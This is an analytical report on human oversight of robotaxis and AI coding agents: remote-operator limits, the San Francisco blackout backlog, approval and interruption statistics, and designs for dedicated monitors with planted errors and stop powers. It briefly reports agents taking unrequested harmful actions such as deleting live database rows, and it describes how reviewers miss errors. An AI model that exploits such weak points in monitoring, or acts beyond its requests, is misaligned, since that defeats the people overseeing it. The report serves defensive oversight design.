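In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks can pull over safely by themselves if no operator responds. The companies' letters also describe what their operators are allowed to do.

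| Company | What a remote operator may do | Main limit | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | Cannot drive the car. A tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph had never been used outside training | Shifts of about nine hours |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Can connect to a car only when software assigns a request | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
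| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Cannot drive the car | Regular breaks, length of shift not given |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Cannot drive the truck | 12-hour shifts |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to say how often their operators step in. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can use the fan-out formula to work out whether 43 cars leave an operator idle or rushed.

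Waymo reported that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence that a capable car does not need someone to watch it continuously. But Waymo compared its cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars carrying a safety driver, so the figure does not show what effect one would have had.

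### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars had performed well early in the blackout, before requests built up in the evening.

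Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some of those cars may not have needed help. Waymo notes in a filing to the California regulator that, without expert review, it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed an operator's answer to proceed.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that stalled Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

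A blackout produces a burst of requests to remote operators because every car in the area has the same problem. If operators are normally busy 20% of the time, a more than fivefold rise in requests will create a backlog that keeps growing until requests fall, however well each operator works.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Its main remedy was to give cars information about power cuts so that they would ask less often, though it says it also improved its staffing for major incidents. As a safeguard, Zoox says it tracks how busy its operators are and can reduce the number of cars available to passengers.

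More operators might not have cleared the streets quickly. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so someone may have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if each operator takes one request at a time. Someone who watched the whole fleet instead of answering requests could have seen which cars to move first.

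### Rules on staffing and response times

A California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The rule would have applied to the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it does not limit how long remote operators can take to respond to a car. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote operators.

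Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to the website Human Progress. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. The same ratio could keep an operator busy if the cars are unreliable, or might leave them with almost nothing to do if the cars are good. A limit on waiting times would deal more directly with what went wrong in San Francisco.

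### A wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

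The car had stopped correctly, and a person then told it to proceed. Waymo says that its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one followed it. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt such assurances. A person who has the final say over commands that auto mode has blocked can make the same mistake by allowing a command that was correctly blocked.

Waymo judges its operators partly on how long they take to handle a request. This gives them a reason to answer before they have looked properly, although nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the operator in Austin was hurrying. A company that measured the people monitoring its AI agents in the same way would risk the same problem.

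### Continuous watching compared with answering requests

Safety drivers have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do badly in vigilance experiments. Remote operators avoid much of this problem because they respond to requests that show them when and where to look, rather than spending hours searching for something rare. If they get tired, they can log out, and at Waymo the software sends the next request to a colleague. A safety driver who needs a rest has to stop the car or find a replacement.

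However, remote operators can help only if the car's software detects that it is in difficulty. The Uber car's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. An earlier sign of trouble was that it had changed its classification of the pedestrian several times in about four seconds, and Uber could have programmed the car to slow down when that happened. A remote operator probably could not have helped, because even a request sent when the car first detected the pedestrian would have left less than six seconds to understand the scene and reply.

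Waymo's cars have to brake or swerve by themselves to avoid a collision, and the company does not rely on remote operators to prevent one. When one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the remote operator's recorded actions all came after the collision. The NTSB says the operator called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Companies also need to review ordinary trips to find cases where a car should have requested help but did not. Tesla and Waymo both check samples of their operators' work, which can reveal wrong answers, but a sample of requests would not include a car that drove into trouble without requesting help.

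### Agents that ask for help and agents that do not

A company could run a similar pool for its AI agents. An agent that cannot tell whether an invoice is a duplicate would stop and ask, and the next free monitor would answer. Coding agents already pause to ask their users questions. The school bus incident suggests that such requests should include evidence. A monitor who is asked only "Is this the test database?" can easily say yes without checking. The monitor is more likely to notice a mistake if the request also shows the database's name, the number of customer records in it and the command the agent is about to run.

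An agent that is confidently wrong will not request human help, but an automated monitor can, because it checks the agent's actions whether or not the agent has signalled doubt. Volvo's emergency braking would have provided such an independent check in Tempe. Uber relied on one person as the main protection against its software's errors, and a company would do the same if it switched off its automated monitor because a human was watching.

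An agent can safely wait for an answer only if it does no harm while waiting. Stationary cars blocked an ambulance in San Francisco, and a paused agent can also cause trouble, for example by keeping a shared file locked. Companies therefore need to decide what an agent should do if no answer comes. They could also copy Zoox and run fewer agents when the monitors are busy.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a customer. If software holds the file until a monitor approves it, the monitor has minutes to decide instead of seconds. This makes the monitor's job more like a remote operator's than a safety driver's. Holding actions works only for those that the company has thought to hold and that can wait.

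An agent that controls moving machinery may have to react within a second, and stopping halfway could be dangerous. Its supervisor would have to watch continuously and could cover very few agents, perhaps only one. The Tempe crash shows that people can fail to pay attention even when they supervise a single machine. Agents that control machinery therefore need an automatic way to reach a safe state, with the human monitor as a backup.

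## Usage records, interviews and surveys from workplaces that run agents

Companies that sell AI agents can record how people supervise the agents at work, as Anthropic does for Claude Code. These records cover user-overseers doing ordinary work without planted errors, so they show what users do but rarely how many problems those users miss.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Half last less than about 45 seconds.)

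Anthropic thinks that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Both trends fit this explanation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more problems. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one. Without those requests, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so interruptions should rise even if users pay no more attention than before. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group among the experienced users.

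Many interruptions have little to do with errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same split holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

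Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the fall does not necessarily indicate complacency.

Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models through its public interface. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A dedicated monitor could help oversee complex tasks, but these are also the hardest for an outsider to judge.

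### When the agent stops to ask

Agents also pause to ask questions. Anthropic found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic puts the figures at 16.4% of turns for clarification requests and 7.1% for interruptions.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found nearly the opposite. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. The two studies covered different users and tasks, and may have counted questions differently. A company that wants its agents to ask for help, as Waymo's cars do, should therefore measure how often they ask in its own work.

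The agent's reasons for asking questions suggest how many of those questions a dedicated monitor could answer. The table's first two columns come from Anthropic's study, and the third is a judgement about who would usually know the answer.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user, who knows what the result is for |
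| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Usually the user |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | Whoever controls access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user or a dedicated monitor |

A monitor could take over most of the last group and perhaps some requests for access. The rest would have to go back to the user, and sending them through a monitor would only add a delay.

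### What a 97% approval rate can show

The 97% approval rate for individual commands does not establish that many people approve them by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this and it may well be true. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Users who refuse 3% may be refusing many more commands than the harmful ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans also does not show that users find more errors in them, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

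The 97% approval rate also leaves out the commands that users have chosen not to review, so it probably understates how much they let through. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists better evidence of whether reviewers really check what they approve: how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, the quality of a sample of their reviews, and whether they notice planted errors. Anthropic measured the last of these in an experiment with paid testers, but not in real work.

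### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also looked for harm in real work. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. The model used two scales. The first measured the severity of any harm, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code, with deleting rows from a live database at 7. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

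Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval included harm that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where auto mode checked the commands. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

The gap may mean that the software protects users better than they protect themselves, as the tester experiment suggests. But Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, and auto mode was not yet the default. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was risky, and that session would have had more chances to cause serious harm.

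Manual approval also did not guarantee that a person saw every command, because many users had written rules that let certain commands run without a request for approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules and checks the commands anyway. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed, and such harm is weak evidence of how well people review the commands they do see.

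The two percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, 24 of each caused serious harm, and Anthropic's systems flagged all of the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes caused serious harm equally often. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged and how many there were altogether.

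### How developers check their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent began. They set limits on it, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then worked out a plan with it and often split a large task into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other form of oversight.

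The developers had little reason to watch agents live, because on important software they mostly assigned tasks that took about a minute or less. When they noticed trouble during a task, it was often through a crude sign such as an unusually long running time. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through seldom worked, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A dedicated monitor could stop the agent, but the developer would still have to rewrite the instructions.

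Reviewing was slow because developers did not know the code as well as if they had written it. Each time the agent fixed something, they also had to check that it had not changed anything else. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They accepted code that passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
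- They trusted the agent in areas they knew little about. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

A monitor with many agents would be tempted by the same shortcuts, especially the last one, since much of the work would be unfamiliar. One developer in the study avoided these shortcuts on serious work, reading and approving every line because colleagues relied on the developer to know exactly how the code behaved. That developer would still have to read the code even if a monitor were hired.

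The interviews contain little about running several agents at once. One developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Similar answers justify that confidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and agents built on similar models may make the same ones.

Agents now work for longer than most of those described in the interviews. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours. Waiting to review the result is reasonable when a task takes a minute and changes a few files, but over several hours an agent has many more chances to do something irreversible before anyone reviews its work.

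### Reports of mental strain

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, March 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about how AI affects them. Among respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry". The survey asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Someone tired from rewriting prompts could also say yes, so 14% is not the share of people exhausted by oversight.

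Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, in contrast to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. The finding may therefore reflect the strain of careful reading more than that of watching many agents at once.

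Respondents felt most productive with three AI tools and less productive with four or more. A single tool can run many agents, so three tools is not a limit on the number of agents one person can watch.

People with brain fry also reported making 39% more major errors. Nobody checked these reports against their work, and the survey cannot show what caused the errors. Tired people probably make more mistakes, but a demanding job could also lead someone to use more AI, feel more exhausted and make more errors. The Decoder notes that BCG sells advice on adopting AI.

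*SWE-chat* offers a more objective measure because it examined the code itself. When users left all the writing to the agent, the code introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that the person and the agent wrote together. This is a correlation, and the projects that people hand over completely may differ from the others. Users objected to or corrected the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, however much of the writing they left to it, but this evidently did not make up for whatever was lost when they stopped writing code.

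Rogelberg quotes Julie Bedard of BCG, who says companies should redesign jobs instead of adding AI to people's existing duties. Moving oversight to a dedicated monitor would be one such redesign. It would spare users some of the strain, but the monitor would be doing full time the kind of work that respondents found most tiring.

### How much work goes into managing agents

Anthropic's staff work with an unusually large number of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Employees responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to see what the agents were doing, which the company calls "meta-work".

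Commentators on oversight have since repeated a statistic about meta-work from Wilmers and colleagues' study. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, repeats another writer's statement that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* dates the two figures to autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and specifies that they are shares of interactive sessions.

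The rise in meta-work suggests that managing agents has become a larger part of what Anthropic's staff use agents for. It doesn't show that people spend 22% of the day watching them, because meta-work includes writing standing instructions and building monitoring software as well as checking output, and an agent does some of the work in each session. In an April 2026 staff survey reported in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), 20% said their job had shifted from doing tasks to managing agents.

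News reports on the same study also differ on how long agents wait for people. Business Today reports that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays come from waiting for a person. Neely notes that an agent left idle overnight counts as waiting, so neither version shows how many extra people Anthropic would need to keep its agents busy.

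### Who does the watching

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. The magazine Exame has reported that some new roles involve supervising agents. But the usage records, the developer interviews and the BCG survey contain no results on people employed only to watch agents. Some employers may know how well such a role works but not have published their findings.

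Several companies leave live checking to software and ask people to review the result. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished code ready for review by morning. Adobe's engineers review finished changes to the company's pricing and promotional pages. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. A dedicated monitor assigned to review those blocks would have to look at all of these sessions, although the agent often finds a safer method without help.

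Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues against relying on human approval. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that it is not the gold standard companies take it for. He explains why in El Español's *Los expertos coinciden*, comparing reviewers to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, may miss a real emergency.

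The comparison fits busy users but is a weaker objection to dedicated monitors, because the watchers at Johns Hopkins Bayview kept most alerts from reaching nurses. Brandwine's point would still apply to the watchers if they grew used to false alarms.

Amazon instead holds the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does, even if they did not approve each step. Every agent has its own identity in Amazon's records, so the logs show which employee it acted for. This should discourage people from assuming that somebody else is checking, but it does not help anyone notice an error in time. El Español also cites Google Cloud's Francis deSouza, who describes agents handling routine security incidents while people provide general supervision. These are policy statements from companies that sell AI, and they include no measured error rates.

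AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still advises customers to require a person's approval for any high-risk or irreversible action by an agent. It recommends notifying an operator about medium-risk actions and letting agents take low-risk, reversible ones alone. Deoras, an AWS executive, told Fortune (2026) that the human in the loop should be someone who understands what goes wrong when an agent is deployed, meaning the scientists who build agents. Deoras did not want to overwhelm ordinary users. This is an argument for giving oversight to specialists, though not necessarily to people with no other duties.

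A dedicated monitor who approves only irreversible actions might not have enough to do. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the example of 40 agents taking a combined 1,200 actions an hour, the monitor would get about ten requests an hour, which would take 20 minutes at two minutes each. If the requests went instead to the 13 users running those agents, each would get less than one an hour.

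Users could probably handle that many during the day, and they would know more about each task than a monitor would. At night they are not there to answer, and AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available. An overnight monitor could approve urgent actions, if users had left enough information to judge them, and leave the rest until morning.

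## Rules and working practices for the monitor's job

A company that hires dedicated monitors has to decide how long each one watches, how to tell whether they are catching problems, and what they may stop. Mitchell and colleagues make proposals on all three in a position paper based on earlier research. It contains no new experiments, so the best tests of their proposals come from other fields, especially airport security.

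### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents degrades the overseer, building on Bainbridge's argument that people lose their skill and their grasp of the situation when a machine does most of the work. They add that the damage can spread to the agents, because developers often train AI models on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

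Much of their evidence on lost skill concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. It gives reason to worry about dedicated monitors but does not measure what happens to them. The measures most relevant to a monitor's job are:

- **Breaks** end a session before attention wears down.
- **Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it.
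- **Shifts** divide long or high-stakes work among several people.
- **Planted errors** show whether an overseer is still checking. A miss can trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.
- **Skill practice** has overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Role separation** gives the checking to someone who does not gain from approving the result.

Most of these rules and practices work even if the monitor is too tired to judge well, because they do not rely on monitors noticing their own tiredness.

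Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The tools do differ in this way, but part of the evidence for harm is people's own reports of struggling to pay attention, which cannot measure how many errors they miss.

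Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no display can relieve the fatigue of a long session. The browser-agent study supports their reply, since its new display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

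Finally, critics say oversight will become obsolete once developers align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that flexible agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. Even if they are right, a monitor can stop being worth the money long before oversight becomes obsolete. If the agents in the 40-agent example caused a tenth as many harms, the monitor would cost about $690 per harm caught instead of $69.

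### Breaks and rotation

At European airports, a security screener may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch before taking a ten-minute break or rotating to another position, such as searching bags by hand. Buser (2023) suggests in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that regulators probably based the limit on laboratory vigilance studies rather than research on baggage screening.

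Buser tested the limit in a laboratory, where two groups of screeners inspected images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Neither group's performance declined, and the breaks had no effect on it. Screeners' readiness to report a threat did shift over time, and working longer may have caused more distress.

In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners worked in a remote room for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Screeners differed widely in how long they worked and how well they performed, so a single limit will not suit everyone.

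*Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation-security research centre CASRA, describes a study of screeners at airport checkpoints. When workload was high, their hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on.

Doctors who read breast X-rays mostly got better as a session continued, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The study suggests they improved because the image stays in view, they decide how long to look, and they may care more about finding a cancer than volunteers do about finding a target in an experiment.

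An agent's log also stays on the screen, but the agents and the alert software set the pace of the work. How long a monitor can safely watch therefore probably depends on the load. In the example, alerts took up 44% of the monitor's time with 40 agents and 87% with 80. The airport studies suggest that a monitor with 80 agents needs relief sooner, although neither study tested people watching agents.

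Frequent rotation also wastes more time in agent monitoring than in airport screening. A screener starting a session can begin at once because each X-ray image can be judged on its own, but a monitor first has to learn what 40 agents are in the middle of doing, which could take up much of a 20-minute session. Longer sessions with an overlap between monitors would waste less time.

Breaks also add to the payroll. Someone who watches for 20 minutes and then rests for ten is at the screen two-thirds of the time, so a round-the-clock post would need 6.3 people instead of 4.2. Monitors could spend the time away from the screen on other work, such as investigating past incidents. They would still be dedicated monitors if they had no other task while watching.

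Air traffic control can also relieve a controller by reducing the workload instead of bringing in a replacement. Gaube and colleagues describe supervisors who track how busy each sector of airspace is and can split a busy sector between controllers or merge neighbouring sectors when traffic is light. A company could likewise move 20 of a monitor's 40 agents to a colleague for a busy hour. Gaube and colleagues do not measure how many errors adjusting sectors this way prevents.

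### Planted threats at airports

Many airports test their screeners with software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for using threat image projection: it makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and measures their performance. In the EU, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set level must take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results.

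*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether screeners' results on planted images reflect their ability to detect real prohibited items. It covers about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one airport. Screeners' hit rates on these images predicted their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in another. Planted images therefore seem to measure a real ability, though imperfectly.

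It is less clear how much planted threats improve detection. Airports usually plant them in 1 to 4% of bags, and this airport planted them in 2.9%. When targets are this rare, people still miss more of them than when targets are common, partly because they look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. Screeners might learn to recognise flaws in the pictures instead of the weapons. The usual method of planting images also records only hits and misses, so a screener who reported every bag would score 100%. Airports can measure false alarms by mixing in complete stored images of harmless bags.

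### How to plant errors in agents' work

A company could adapt the method for a monitor of AI agents in four steps:

1. **Insert a fault.** The company adapts a fault from a past incident to a live session, for example by showing the monitor a file transfer to the wrong customer. Software makes sure that the transfer cannot happen, whatever the monitor decides.
2. **Record the response.** Software logs the decision, how long it took, how many agents the monitor was watching and how long they had been on duty. It also logs how the monitor treats similar harmless actions.
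3. **Estimate the hit rate.** This is the number of planted errors caught in time divided by the number shown.
4. **Change the work.** If the hit rate is too low, the company reduces the number of agents, relieves the monitor or provides training. It then plants more errors to see whether the change helped.

The software should show that a fault was planted right after the monitor makes a decision about it, as airport screening software does. Otherwise the monitor might phone a customer or shut down a project over an error that never happened.

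A few planted errors give a very uncertain estimate. Suppose a monitor catches eight out of ten. The estimated hit rate is 80%, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126

or about 13 percentage points. The table shows the 95% range for the true hit rate, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Planted errors | Caught | Estimated hit rate | 95% range |
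|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 25 | 20 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Ten planted errors are too few to reliably tell a good monitor from one who misses 40% of problems. If the company relieved everyone who caught fewer than eight, it would relieve a monitor with a true hit rate of 80% about a third of the time. A monitor with a true hit rate of 60% would pass about one time in six.

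Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. This means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. They use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict how reliability changes with the number of images:

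new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the ratio of the new test's length to the original's. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a test 3.86 times as long, or about 386 images.

A monitor of agents would take a long time to see that many planted alerts. If 2.9% of their 13 alerts an hour were planted, they would see about three in an eight-hour shift. They would need 33 shifts to see 100 and about six months of full-time work to see 386. By then, the monitor's habits or the agents could have changed.

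Combining the results of several monitors is much faster. Five monitors would together see 100 planted errors in about a week, which is enough for a rough estimate of how well the arrangement works but too few to judge any one monitor. To test whether 40 agents are too many, the company could compare hit rates with 20 agents and with 40. According to the formula used earlier to plan an experiment with agents, it would need about 81 planted errors at each load to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 60%.

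Errors planted among the alerts test only whether the monitor recognises problems the software has already flagged, so the company also needs to plant errors that the software misses. In the example with 40 agents, only about one such error occurs naturally in each shift, so planting even three more would quadruple the number and inflate the estimate.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to improve their score on it. A company can reduce both problems by using a single miss only as a reason to offer a break, since decisions about someone's job need far more evidence.

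### Practice and independence

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies that found recurrent training necessary to keep screeners' detection performance high. International rules also require it. This supports regular practice, specifically in detection, since that is what the screeners practise. A monitor of AI agents could practise detection by working through recordings of past incidents.

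Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to practise the underlying work, so a monitor of coding agents would spend some time writing code without AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners, which suggests knowing the work helps. The paper does not show how much practice a monitor needs to keep that knowledge.

*The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, uses pilots, who regularly have to fly without the autopilot, as its model for keeping skills up. It raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to sense that a clause is missing. Nobody knows how soon monitors of agents would lose similar skills, so a company would have to test its own monitors. If they spent one day in five on practice, a round-the-clock post would need 5.25 people instead of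 4.2, before allowing for breaks.

Role separation is hard to combine with this expertise because the people who know an agent's work best are often those who want its results. A company could recruit monitors from the same profession but have them report to a different manager, whose bonus does not depend on how much the agents produce. Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Both ideas are sensible, but the paper does not measure how many errors either would prevent.

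### The power to stop an agent

Even a skilled and independent monitor cannot prevent problems without the means to act. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's ability to intervene from the feasibility of intervening at a given moment. Ability includes permission, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation. Feasibility depends on the effort, cost, urgency and risk of the action. For example, a monitor with a stop button might be able to halt a payment agent, but stopping a payment might not be feasible if it clears in one second.

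Their air-traffic example sets out what controllers and supervisors can do when AI tools predict flight paths and recommend ways to avoid collisions. The right-hand column of the table lists suggested equivalents for AI agents.

| Power in air traffic control | Equivalent for a monitor of agents |
|---|---|
| Override or ignore a recommendation | Block an action or pause an agent |
| Seek verification from a pilot or supervisor | Ask the user what the task was for |
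| Disable a faulty AI function and return to manual procedures | Remove an agent's access to payments and have staff make them |
| Share out the workload | Pass some agents to another monitor |
| Escalate to an on-call technical team | Call the engineer or security specialist responsible |
| Switch to a basic backup system | Stop new tasks and let current ones reach a safe stopping point |

Controllers can use the first of these powers immediately and without permission, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while people decide what to do. Most agents can be paused, so a monitor can usually pause one first and ask the user afterwards. For agents that it cannot simply switch off, a company needs a plan similar to the backup system in air traffic control, which provides just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

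The comparison is limited because controllers direct the traffic themselves, so checking the AI is part of their ordinary work. Their supervisors are closer to dedicated monitors, although they also manage workload and staff. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can fail if it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. For the same reason, a company should name one person to decide whether a paused agent may continue.

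Monitors also need protection from blame for reasonable pauses. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and C the cost of pausing a harmless action. A pause is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If a harmful action would lose the company $2,000 and a needless pause costs $20, the monitor should pause the agent whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%. Nearly all of those pauses could turn out to be unnecessary. A monitor who gets an angry message after each one will wait until they are much more certain. A company can review a pattern of poor decisions without punishing individual pauses that were reasonable at the time.

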